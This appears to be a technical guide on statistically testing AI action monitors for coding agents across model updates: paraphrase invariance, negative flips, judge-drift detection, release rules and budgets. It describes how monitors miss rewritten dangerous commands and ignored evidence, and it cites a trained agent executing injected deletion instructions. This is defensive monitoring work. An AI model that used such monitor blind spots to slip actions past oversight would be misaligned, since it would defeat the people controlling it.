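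Before testing the new model, the tester should run the whole comparison with the old version standing in for the new one, so that the old version is compared with itself. Kaplan calls this a null test. The difference should be close to zero, and if it isn't, there is an error in the test software or the statistics.

### A worked comparison of 400 pairs

Suppose a tester takes 400 seeds from 400 different sessions and writes one equivalent command for each. M_old and M_new each judge 384 of the seeds correctly, so a fixed suite would show no change in accuracy, but their results for the invariance relation differ.

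| | New version satisfies the relation | New version violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version satisfies the relation | 366 | 22 |
| Old version violates it | 4 | 8 |

The number of violations rises from 12 to 30, or from 3% to 7.5%. McNemar's exact test checks whether chance could explain the rise. It ignores the 374 pairs on which the versions agree, since these favour neither version. If the update had no effect on the violation rate, each of the other 26 pairs would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 22 is

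*p* = 2 × [C(26,0) + C(26,1) + C(26,2) + C(26,3) + C(26,4)] / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.0005

where C(26,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of 26.

Using the same pairs for both versions makes the test more sensitive. If the tester ignored the pairing and compared 12 violations in 400 with 30 in 400, Fisher's exact test would give a *p*-value of about 0.006, twelve times as large as the paired test's.

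A noisier model would also produce more violations, so the small *p*-value is not enough to attribute the increase to the rewrites. The tester also needs placebo results for the same seeds. Suppose trailing whitespace flips 8 verdicts under M_old and 10 under M_new. The noise floors are then 2% and 2.5%, and the excess flip rate rises from 1% to 5%. Treating the two sets of flips as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 1 to 7 points for that four-point rise, so the rewrites probably contributed.

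If whitespace changes had flipped 28 verdicts under M_new, the model's excess flip rate would be only 0.5%. The new model would then be less consistent in general, which is also a defect, but rewording would not be the cause.

### Missed dangers and unnecessary blocks

The 30 violations include errors with very different consequences. The tester can separate them by the seeds' labels, because a violation on a dangerous seed includes a missed danger and one on a harmless seed includes an unnecessary block. Suppose half of the 400 seeds were dangerous and half were harmless.

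| Seeds | Violations under the old version only | Violations under the new version only | McNemar *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dangerous | 3 | 6 | 0.51 |
| 200 harmless | 1 | 16 | 0.0003 |

This example gives strong evidence that the new version blocks more harmless commands when the agent writes them differently. Whether it also misses more dangerous commands is unclear, because a split of 3 to 6 could easily be due to chance. The tester would need a larger number of dangerous seeds to find out. Reporting only the overall *p*-value of 0.0005 could lead readers to assume that the monitor had become less safe.

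If the seeds come from logs and have no labels, a person can label just the 26 on which the versions differ.

Directional relations are harder to compare because they may not apply to the same seeds in both versions. If M_new blocks fewer of the smaller actions in a widening relation, it has fewer chances to violate the relation and may appear to improve. The tester should compare violations only on seeds that both versions blocked, and report how many seeds this leaves out. The label for the smaller action also doesn't always settle the label for the larger one. If the smaller action is dangerous, so is the larger one, and allowing it is a false negative. If the smaller action is harmless, blocking it was a false positive, but someone still has to judge the larger one.

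### Twenty rewrites of one seed

The worked example uses one rewrite per seed, so the pairs are roughly independent. A tester with 20 rewrites of each of 50 seeds has 1,000 pairs, but much less evidence than 1,000 independent pairs would provide, because all 20 pairs from a seed share that seed's verdict. If the model gives an unusual verdict on the seed, all 20 can become violations at once.

Kaur's correction for related cases divides the number of pairs by the design effect to estimate how many independent pairs would be as informative. With 20 rewrites per seed and a correlation of 0.8 between their results, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.8 = 16.2, so 1,000 pairs are as informative as about 62 independent ones.

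| Rewrites of each of 50 seeds | Pairs | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.8 | 56 |
| 5 | 250 | 4.2 | 60 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 16.2 | 62 |

At this correlation, no number of rewrites could raise the total above 62.5 (50/0.8). Additional rewrites still help find forms that the monitor handles badly, but estimating the violation rate more precisely requires more seeds.

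A design effect of 16.2 also means that the true standard error is about four times the one calculated by treating the 1,000 pairs as independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites evidence of similar errors in practice, where correct standard errors can be more than three times those usually reported.

McNemar's test can be badly misleading on such data because it treats pairs from the same seed as independent. Suppose M_new gives an odd verdict on two seeds, which turns all 40 of their pairs into violations, while M_old fails on 10 of the 20 pairs from a third seed. The test compares 40 with 10 and gives *p* ≈ 0.00002, even though only three seeds are involved. A fairer test randomly swaps the old and new results for whole seeds and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Three seeds allow eight arrangements,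 and four of them produce a difference of 30 or more in either direction, so *p* = 0.5.

For a confidence interval, the tester can resample by seed, a procedure called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 50 seeds at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and keep all the rewrites of each.
2. Calculate the difference between the two versions' excess flip rates.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

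Weng and colleagues used 10,000 rounds and kept all the results for each case together. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used 1,000 rounds and kept all the steps from each agent session together, since these share a request and much of their history. A tester who takes several seeds from one session should also keep them together. The method is unreliable when only a few seeds have violations, and when none do, it gives an interval of zero width.

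### Testing many relations

A team with 20 relations will probably want a separate result for each. If the update changed nothing and each of the 20 tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests were independent.

Holm's correction keeps the overall chance of any false positive at 5% or below. The tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest of *k* values with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. For example, if four relations give *p*-values of 0.0005, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the new version counts as significantly worse on only the first two relations.

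Yang and colleagues applied this correction to 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges. Only two remained significant, both comparing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up.

The correction makes small regressions harder to find. With 20 relations, the smallest *p*-value must be 0.0025 or less to count as significant. Even if every difference between the versions is a regression, McNemar's exact test can reach that level only when they differ on at least ten pairs. A relation tested on 50 seeds may not produce that many. A team can avoid the problem by combining similar relations in advance, such as all the rewrites that swap long and short option names. But combining all the relations can hide real changes. In Kaplan's preliminary run, an average over seven kinds of behaviour did not move, although some of them had clearly shifted.

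Kaplan then chose two of those behaviours for the main experiment and wrote new questions for them, because the original questions had already influenced the choice. Similarly, if a tester notices after testing that one relation looks worse, the fair way to confirm it is to rerun that relation on new seeds.

### Negative flips on the seeds

The 384 correct verdicts under each version need not be the same 384, because gains on some seeds can offset negative flips on others. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured negative flips in image classifiers. They compared two copies of ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting points. Both copies were 78.3% accurate, but they gave different answers for 10.4% of images. If half of these differences went each way, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of images.

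That figure is a share of all images. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* instead divides by the number of cases the old model got right, which turns 5.2% into 6.6%. For a monitor, a useful version is the percentage of dangerous actions the old model blocked that the new model allows.

Yan and colleagues also calculated how many negative flips would occur if the two models' errors were unrelated, by multiplying the old model's accuracy by the new model's error rate. In one experiment, two training runs of the same design each had an error rate of about 30%, so unrelated errors would have produced negative flips on 21% of images. The actual figure was 6.4%, or about 30% of that. If two monitors that each missed 17% of dangerous actions followed the same ratio, about 4% of all dangerous actions would be ones the old monitor blocked and the new one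 allowed. Image classifiers are a distant comparison, but the calculation shows that a new monitor can miss many actions the old one caught even when their miss rates are equal.

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4%, with almost no change in accuracy. They trained the new model to imitate the old one, giving extra weight to images the old one had classified correctly. Only the company that trains the model can use this method.

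*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea from accuracy to robustness, since an update can also make a model easier to fool with altered inputs. The 22 pairs that only M_new violates show a similar loss of robustness, but to ordinary rewording rather than to an attack.

Some apparent negative flips are noise. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) criticises the usual practice of counting them from a single run of each model, which can record a chance change in verdict as a flip or miss a real change in how often a model blocks an input. Suppose M_old blocks a dangerous command in all of ten runs and M_new in six of ten. A single comparison would show no flip 60% of the time. Even all twenty runs leave some doubt, since Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.09. The tester should rerun individual negative flips many times before treating them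 as real.

### AgentAssay's tests for whole agents

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies related statistics to agents, whose behaviour varies from run to run. A test passes if the whole confidence interval for the success rate is at or above a required level, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. For example, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs has an interval from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive if the required level is 85%. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the lower end of the interval is just above 85%, so the agent passes.

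AgentAssay reports a regression between two versions only if the difference is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum chosen in advance. It reports a pass only if the difference is not significant and the test had enough runs to detect a drop of that size. The second condition is valuable for monitors because a small test that finds no difference would otherwise look like proof of safety.

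Bhardwaj also covers metamorphic relations. If the old version rarely violates a relation and the new version's violation rate is higher by more than the chosen minimum, this is evidence of a regression. The proposed significance tests treat the two versions' results as independent samples, but McNemar's test is better for a monitor whose old and new versions judge the same stored pairs.

AgentAssay can also save runs by testing sequentially, stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the required success rate is 90% and the team wants to detect a fall to 80%. Bhardwaj gives an average of 52 runs if the agent hasn't got worse and 34 if it has. The paper's own formulas give about 54 in both cases, which is still only about half what a fixed-size test would need. In the paper's experiments, sequential testing saved 78% of runs.

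Two of AgentAssay's other techniques are less useful for monitors. Behavioural fingerprints summarise a run in 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool. They detected changes in 86% of trials where pass-or-fail results detected none. However, a monitor that returns one word leaves little to summarise, and a changed fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean worse performance. The other technique, analysing recorded runs, needs no new model calls, but old recordings cannot show what verdicts a new model would give.

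### Evidence that never reaches the monitor

A monitor can also fail because of the software around the model. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) reports 18 confirmed cases, across 11 groups of projects, where safety evidence failed to reach the component that needed it. One involved NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to language-model applications. A detector found a forbidden pattern in the output and returned a positive result, but the software never connected that result to the decision to block, so the output went through.

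Liao sorts the cases by which link in the chain broke:

- In five cases, the evidence was attached to a different object from the one the monitor read.
- In five, the monitor's result did not lead to the intended action.
- In four, two records described the same event and the software used the wrong one.
- In four, the monitor did not cover a new kind of input, such as images or streamed text.

In 14 of the 18, the failure affected an actual control, such as blocking an output or interrupting a tool call.

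Liao compared the software just before and just after each repair. This proves that the earlier version was broken, but not that an update broke it, since Liao did not establish that any of the 18 cases had previously worked. The cases are also weak evidence of how common such failures are, because Liao searched for likely examples. A random batch of 55 accepted code changes contained none.

Metamorphic tests can miss these failures. If a command never reaches the model, rewriting the command cannot change the verdict, and every invariance relation holds. Liao's alternative is a canary contract, a test that puts a known marker only where the software has changed, then checks separately that the monitor receives it and that the right action follows. For a coding agent, a tester could add a policy rule that forbids a harmless made-up command, then have the agent propose that command through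 the shell, through a typed tool and inside a script. The saved prompts show whether the command reached the model, and the final decisions show whether the software applied the verdict.

### Telling a changed monitor from a changed agent

In live use, a team may see the share of blocked actions rise without knowing why. The agent may be attempting more dangerous actions, or the vendor may have replaced the model behind the monitor without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this problem for products that a language model grades continuously.

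The method uses anchors, a fixed set of examples with human labels. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores one of them. Because the anchors are fixed, a change in the judge can affect their scores but a change in the product cannot. If the anchor scores shift before the main scores fall, or within a set period afterwards, the method attributes the fall to the judge. If only the main scores fall, it attributes the fall to the product.

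Repeatedly checking the anchors with a conventional statistical test increases the chance of a false alarm. In Li's experiments, such a test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the sequences in which nothing had changed.

Li instead treats each new score as a bet that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1, tends to grow if the scores keep departing from their original average, and shrinks when a bet loses. If the judge has not changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the team checks. For a monitor with one kind of verdict, tested for both strictness and leniency, an overall false-alarm rate of 10% allows 5% for each test, so the alarm would sound when the stake for either test reaches 20.

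Li tested a switch of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash with 200 anchors, scoring one anchor for every five ordinary items. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the switch to a change in the product, but this was partly because the new judge was more lenient and the main alarm responded only to falling scores.

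A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it also lowered the product's scores. With the longest waiting period, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. The abstract reports the second figure as 240 of 240, but the results table contains only 120 such runs. The median delay was 370 items for chatbot answers and 205 for summaries.

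The method can give misleading results when it uses too few anchors. Li tested it by artificially shifting the judge, using 50 anchors and scoring one for every 20 items. The main alarm usually went off first, and in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers the method attributed the shift to the product, although only the judge had changed. Allow-or-block verdicts contain less information than graded scores, so an action monitor would probably need even more anchors.

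The method also misses changes in the agent when the monitor changes at about the same time. If both alarms sound within the waiting period, it reports only the change in the monitor, because a changed monitor's scores are no longer reliable evidence about the agent. A team that updates both in the same week would have to compare the old and new monitors on stored actions before drawing any conclusion about the agent.

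## Deciding whether to deploy the new version

After comparing the two versions, the team knows how many labelled cases each one got wrong and how many relations each one violated. A low number of violations does not justify deployment by itself, because a monitor that allows everything satisfies every invariance relation. The proof takes one line:

If M(*x*) = allow for every input *x*, then M(*x*) = allow = M(T(*x*)) for every *x* and every rewrite T.

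Most directional relations have the same weakness, because a verdict that never changes cannot change in the wrong direction.

A monitor can also achieve a low violation rate by being too lenient. An invariance relation is violated when the monitor blocks either the seed or its follow-up but not both, so the violation rate cannot exceed the sum of the block rates on seeds and follow-ups. If an update lowers both block rates from 20% to 2%, the highest possible violation rate falls from 40% to 4%, even if the monitor is no better at recognising equivalent commands.

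### Consistency without accuracy

Pinneri and Louizos ran into this problem when they trained their six guard models to be more consistent. For each set of paraphrased answers, they calculated one target score and trained the model, without human labels, to move its scores for the set towards that target. The simplest target was the average of the set's scores.

Training towards the average cut the share of answers with mid-range scores that had at least one flip from 52% to 14% for the larger models and from 59% to 3% for the smaller ones. But accuracy on BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot answers with human safety labels, fell by 0.7% and 1.3% respectively. The training had pushed scores towards "safe", and in some models it left no answers in the confidently unsafe group.

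A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a guard gives four versions of an unsafe answer a score of 0.1 and an oddly phrased fifth version 0.9. The average is 0.26, so the training lowers the one wrong score but also raises the four correct ones. (This may not be the whole story. For the smaller models, the paper also lacks a flip rate for confidently safe answers, which a push towards "safe" would not explain.)

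A better training target avoided the loss of accuracy on average, but a model trained with it can still be consistent without being accurate. The smaller ShieldGemma model ended with the lowest average flip rate of the six, 6.5%, yet it classified only 49% of the BeaverTails answers correctly. Its accuracy was about as low before the training. A team that chose a guard by flip rate alone would have picked one that was no more accurate than random guessing on this test.

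### Combining labels with relations

Labelled cases catch a monitor that always gives the same verdict, while relations can find faults on forms missing from those cases. The table shows four faulty monitors and the tests that would catch them, assuming the labelled suite contains only force-pushes written with `--force` and deletions of a single directory.

| Faulty monitor | Labelled cases | Invariance relations | Directional relations |
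|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Blocks everything | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Blocks `git push --force` but allows `git push -f` | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Blocks deleting one directory but allows deleting two | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The first two monitors would also fail the stricter directional relation, which requires the verdict to change from "block" to "allow" when explicit permission is given. This relation can catch them because it specifies the correct verdict for both cases, which makes it a pair of labelled cases.

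If the suite has no labelled example of a dangerous action, all three kinds of test will miss a monitor that allows every form of that action. A sensible minimum is therefore one dangerous and one harmless labelled case for each entry in the policy. Auto mode's list of more than forty blocked actions would need at least 80 cases.

### A release rule

Bhardwaj proposes a release gate with three outcomes. The gate releases the new version if the tests pass and cover enough of the system's behaviour, holds it back if they fail, and refers it to a person if the results are inconclusive or the coverage is too low. A monitor needs a more detailed rule, because different patterns of results call for different remedies.

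| Labelled cases | Rewritten pairs | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse | No more violations | No regression large enough to detect | Deploy after a silent trial |
| No worse | More violations | The new model depends more on wording | Repair and retest |
| Worse | No more violations | The standard has shifted for all forms alike | Adjust the threshold and retest |
| More needless blocks, no more misses | Any new violations are also needless blocks | The new model is stricter | Deploy if within tolerance, otherwise adjust the threshold or repair |
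| Worse | More violations | The new model judges these actions less well | Keep the old version |
| Unclear | Unclear | Too few cases | Add seeds or ask a person to decide |

If the new version repeatedly allows a plainly dangerous action that the old version blocked, the team should keep the old version until the problem is fixed, even if the table supports deployment and the averages look good.

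Adjusting the threshold helps only if the new version still separates dangerous actions from harmless ones. If the classifier returns a score, the team can set each version's threshold so that both have the same false-positive rate, then compare how many dangerous actions each one misses. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared chatbot safety classifiers this way, mostly setting each to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats.

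A monitor that returns only a word has no cutoff to adjust. The team can reword an instruction such as "err on the side of blocking" or add exceptions to the policy, but the effect is hard to predict. When Guo told two versions of Opus to accept about the same share of papers, the gap between them widened. The team should check any adjustment on cases it did not use to choose the wording.

### How much worse is acceptable

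Missing a dangerous item usually does more harm than blocking a harmless one, so each error needs its own tolerance. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) accepted a repair to a safety classifier only if recall fell by no more than one preset amount and the share of harmless items blocked rose by no more than another. They measured both changes on examples that were not used to make the repair.

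The tolerances should reflect how common dangerous actions are. In the earlier calculation, a stricter model missed 8% of dangerous actions instead of 17% but blocked 1.4% of harmless ones instead of 0.4%. If 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, the update prevents 0.9 misses and causes about 100 extra blocks, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 110 times as harmful as a needless block. If 100 in 10,000 are dangerous, that threshold falls to 11 times.

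How many needless blocks are worth accepting to prevent one miss depends on the action. Publishing a credential can do far more harm than 110 interruptions, while deleting a build directory that the next build recreates does very little. A team could allow no repeatable new misses for irreversible actions and a rise of a few points in the miss rate for reversible ones. Needless blocks can also reduce safety, since frustrated users may turn the monitor off.

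The worked comparison of 400 pairs shows how to apply tolerances. On the 200 harmless seeds, violations rose by 7.5 percentage points, with a 90% interval from about 4.2 to 10.8. If the team had set a tolerance of 3 points, the new version would clearly fail. On the 200 dangerous seeds, violations rose by 1.5 points, with an interval from about −1 to 4. With a tolerance of 2 points, that result would be inconclusive because the interval includes values above and below 2.

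A tight tolerance requires many cases. If the two versions were equally good and disagreed as often as they did on those dangerous seeds, the team would need about 700 dangerous seeds for an 80% chance of confirming that the miss rate rose by less than 2 points. With 200 seeds, it would have the same chance of confirming a tolerance of nearly 4 points. Bhardwaj suggests at most 30 trials per scenario for routine checks, which is enough to detect drops of 15 points or more. That is too coarse for a monitor, because the check could fail to detect a rise in the miss rate from 17% to 30%.

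### When the old version has a retirement date

The team can keep the old version only while the provider still offers it. According to *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It gave 61 days' notice for Sonnet 4.5, from 30 September to 30 November 2026. Anthropic could retire Sonnet 4.6, auto mode's launch model, as early as 17 February 2027, but to do so on that date it would have to give notice by 19 December 2026.

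OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months' notice for specialised variants, including Codex models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. Preview models may get only two weeks' notice, which is too little time to test and repair a monitor.

A team that expects its current model to be retired should run that model several times on every seed and follow-up and save the results, since it cannot rerun the model after retirement. It should also test other available models besides the recommended replacement. If none passes, the team can deploy the best candidate and restrict the agent where that candidate fails. For example, if the candidate misses dangerous force-pushes, a fixed rule can send every force-push to a person. Organisations that use Auto-review can take similar precautions, although OpenAI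 chooses the reviewer's model.

The new model may not accept the old model's settings. Anthropic's API version dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts a temperature setting, and earlier versions reject non-default temperatures for Claude 4.7 and later models. A team that ran Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero therefore cannot run Sonnet 5 that way, and the noise floor may rise.

### Converting commands to a standard form

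If a new model handles `git push --force` correctly but not `git push -f`, a program N can convert the short option to the long one before the model reads the command. Whenever N(*a*) = N(T(*a*)), the model receives the same text for *a* and T(*a*), so only noise can make its verdicts differ. ToolRosetta's parser removes its format effects in this way.

The conversion makes verdicts consistent but not necessarily right. If the model misjudges the standard form, it will now misjudge every form, so the team should choose the form the model judges most accurately in labelled cases. A mistake in the conversion can also hide a danger. For example, a program that rewrote `--force` as `--force-with-lease` would show the monitor a safer command than the one that runs.

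Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested *CARE*, a command checker that starts with this kind of conversion. It removes wrappers such as `bash -c`, normalises quotation marks and decodes simple disguises. It then scores the command on what it does, which files it touches, its structure and whether it matches known attack patterns. CARE allows low-scoring commands and blocks high-scoring ones. If a score falls in between, CARE blocks the command when there is strong evidence of danger and otherwise sends it to a language model.

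On 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous, CARE caught 75.9% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 0.9% of the harmless ones, consulting the language model only 23 times. Its false-positive rate was higher, at 8% to 13%, on other collections of harmless commands, including some that looked dangerous. The main ablation experiments switched off the later scoring layers one at a time but not the conversion, so they do not show how much the conversion contributed.

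CARE also shows that small changes to a cutoff can have large effects. With the language model switched off, lowering the cutoff from 0.15 to 0.10 raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 75.9% to 96.8%, but it also raised false positives from 1.8% to 23.1%. Raising the cutoff to 0.20 instead reduced detection to 65% without reducing false positives.

Adding the language model made CARE less safe in one test. Liu and colleagues had a coding model write 600 attack commands, 75% of which ran successfully without a guard. CARE's fixed rules alone reduced this to 37%, but switching on the language model raised it to 52.5%, because the model allowed some commands that the rules had flagged. The same model had written the attacks, which may have made it more likely to allow them.

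A monitor that converts each command to a standard form should keep the original in its logs. If the model reads both versions, however, the original wording can still affect its verdict. The team also needs to test rewrites that the conversion does not cover, since the ones it does cover will now almost always pass.

### Judging effects and permissions

Standard forms do not help much with scripts, because two very different programs can have the same effect. A monitor could instead judge a record of what the command does, such as the traces that Tether produces. Commands with the same effects would then look the same to the monitor, as long as the trace captured every relevant effect.

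Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that even an action's effect is not enough to determine whether it is harmful. In their view, an action is harmful if it uses more authority than the user granted, and the text of a command such as `delete_user(7731)` does not show what the user granted. They propose a mechanical check outside the model that compares the authority an action uses with the authority the user has given.

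This is a strong argument for limiting an agent's permissions, because a monitor's mistake about `main` does no damage if the agent's account cannot overwrite `main`. It is a weaker argument against using language models as monitors. Action monitors usually receive the user's request, which is evidence of what the user authorised, and a mechanical check cannot easily determine whether "clean up old branches" includes remote ones. Li and Zhao list two unsolved problems: how to specify authority for open-ended tasks, and how permissions should pass from an agent to its sub-agents.

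### Training the monitor to be consistent

A team that controls a monitor's weights can train it to give equivalent inputs the same verdict. To avoid the bias towards "safe", Pinneri and Louizos replaced the average of the paraphrases' safety scores with a target that depends on how the scores are spread. The target is the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, and the 75th if a few look much more dangerous. For a roughly symmetric set, it is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

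With this target, the average flip rate fell by between 45% (in the larger LLaMA Guard) and 81%. Accuracy rose in five of the six models, and the average gain across all six was about 1.6 percentage points. The average flip rate gives equal weight to confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe answers, although the safe group is far larger, so the total number of flips may have fallen by a quite different percentage.

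The gains carried over only partly to styles not included in training, such as legal language. Flips among confidently unsafe answers fell in all six models, but flips among confidently safe answers rose in three, for example from 19% to 27% in the larger Granite model. For a coding agent, that rise would mean more needless blocks when commands take an unfamiliar form.

Pinneri and Louizos also recommend temperature scaling for models that a team cannot retrain. Scaling makes a model's scores more or less extreme but leaves each one on the same side of 0.5, so it cannot change any allow-or-block verdict at that cutoff. The lower flip rates they report within some confidence groups arise because scaling moves answers between groups.

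Any trained monitor needs the full set of tests again. Li and Zhao describe an experiment in which a base model refused a hidden instruction to delete a user account, but a version trained to reject such instructions carried out the deletion in 78% of attacks. Training hosted models is also becoming harder. OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027, and its fine-tuned models retire when their base models do.

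Sandoval and Topcu correct a classifier without retraining it. Small probes use its internal state to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong, and the software reverses the probable errors. Across three classifiers and two datasets, this caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed, while the change in the share of harmless items blocked ranged from −5.3 to +7.0 points. When new kinds of harmful content appeared, updating the probes with a limited number of new labels restored performance to within tolerance in 79 of 100 episodes. The method requires access to the model's internal state, and a model update would normally require new probes.

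### Keeping the suite useful

Every repair makes some old tests less informative, so the suite needs new tests. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent regression set and on a fresh set. For a monitor, the fresh set should contain new seeds and some relations that the team has never used to adjust the prompt, the standard form or the model. If the team studies failures on a held-out relation to fix them, that relation joins the regular suite and a new one replaces it.

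Incidents are a good source of seeds. Suppose the monitor allows `git push origin :old-login` and the agent deletes a branch that a colleague needs. The team can add the exact case to the permanent set, along with a harmless counterpart in which the user explicitly asked for the deletion. The team can then add some rewrites of both cases to the regular suite and hold others back. If the team fixes only the colon syntax, the held-out rewrites may show that the underlying fault remains.

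Comparing the suite with recent logs shows whether it still resembles ordinary work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes recent conversations with the current model, generates the candidate's next response to each, and grades the responses with fixed instructions to predict how the candidate will behave after release. Grading live conversations the same way after release shows how accurate the prediction was. Monitors are easier to replay than conversational models because both versions can evaluate the same stored input. However, the replay covers only one decision, because the agent's later actions would have been different if the new version had blocked an action that the old one allowed.

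### Running the new version silently

In a silent trial, or shadow deployment, the old version continues to make the decisions while the software records the new version's verdicts on the same live actions. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that, for software that controls robots, isolated tests found 60% of the regressions detected before release and the silent trial found the other 40%. One fault, unstable retrying, appeared only under live timing. Monitors have fewer timing problems, but live sessions can still contain long histories and unusual commands that a test suite lacks.

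Silent trials are especially good at finding needless blocks. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker for an AI agent's output that included a rule against repeated text. On its first day, the rule wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The developers fixed the rule before the checker could act on its results, and the next 26 days passed without an alarm. A checker that never raised alarms would have been just as quiet, so better evidence that this one still worked came from a separate test after the fix, in which it caught all six planted faults and raised no false alarms on four sound examples.

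*RADE* proposes measuring drift as the share of live actions on which the two versions disagree. Reviewers should read the cases where they disagree. They should also read a random sample of the actions that both versions allowed, because the drift statistic doesn't capture errors that both versions make.

### A worked budget

Suppose a team has 400 labelled seeds, half of them dangerous, and writes one follow-up case for each. It also adds 50 fresh seeds with two follow-ups each. The table shows the number of model calls for one update.

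| Part of the test | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds, three runs on both versions | 400 × 3 × 2 | 2,400 |
| Follow-ups on both versions | 400 × 2 | 800 |
| Trailing-whitespace control on both versions | 400 × 2 | 800 |
| Old version compared with itself | 400 × 5 | 2,000 |
| Held-out relations on 100 seeds | 100 × 2 | 200 |
| Fresh seeds, three runs, plus two follow-ups | 50 × 5 × 2 | 500 |
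| Ten reruns of 40 suspicious pairs | 40 × 2 × 10 × 2 | 1,600 |
| Silent trial on 10,000 live actions | 10,000 × 1 | 10,000 |
| Total | | 18,300 |

A two-stage monitor needs more calls. The team can save calls by starting with a quick check, such as the 200-call audit, and stopping if the new version is clearly unusable.

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 agent trials for $227, or about 3 cents each. At that price, the 8,300 calls before the silent trial would cost roughly $250 and the full test roughly $550, though the actual price depends on the model and the length of the session history. Testing whole agents can cost far more. Bhardwaj estimates $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model.

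Reviewers' time is likely to cost more than the calls. If the versions disagree on 1% of the live actions, reviewers will have to read 100 disagreements, the 40 suspicious pairs, and perhaps 100 randomly chosen actions that both versions allowed. At five minutes each, those 240 items take 20 hours, or 40 hours if two experts judge each one independently.
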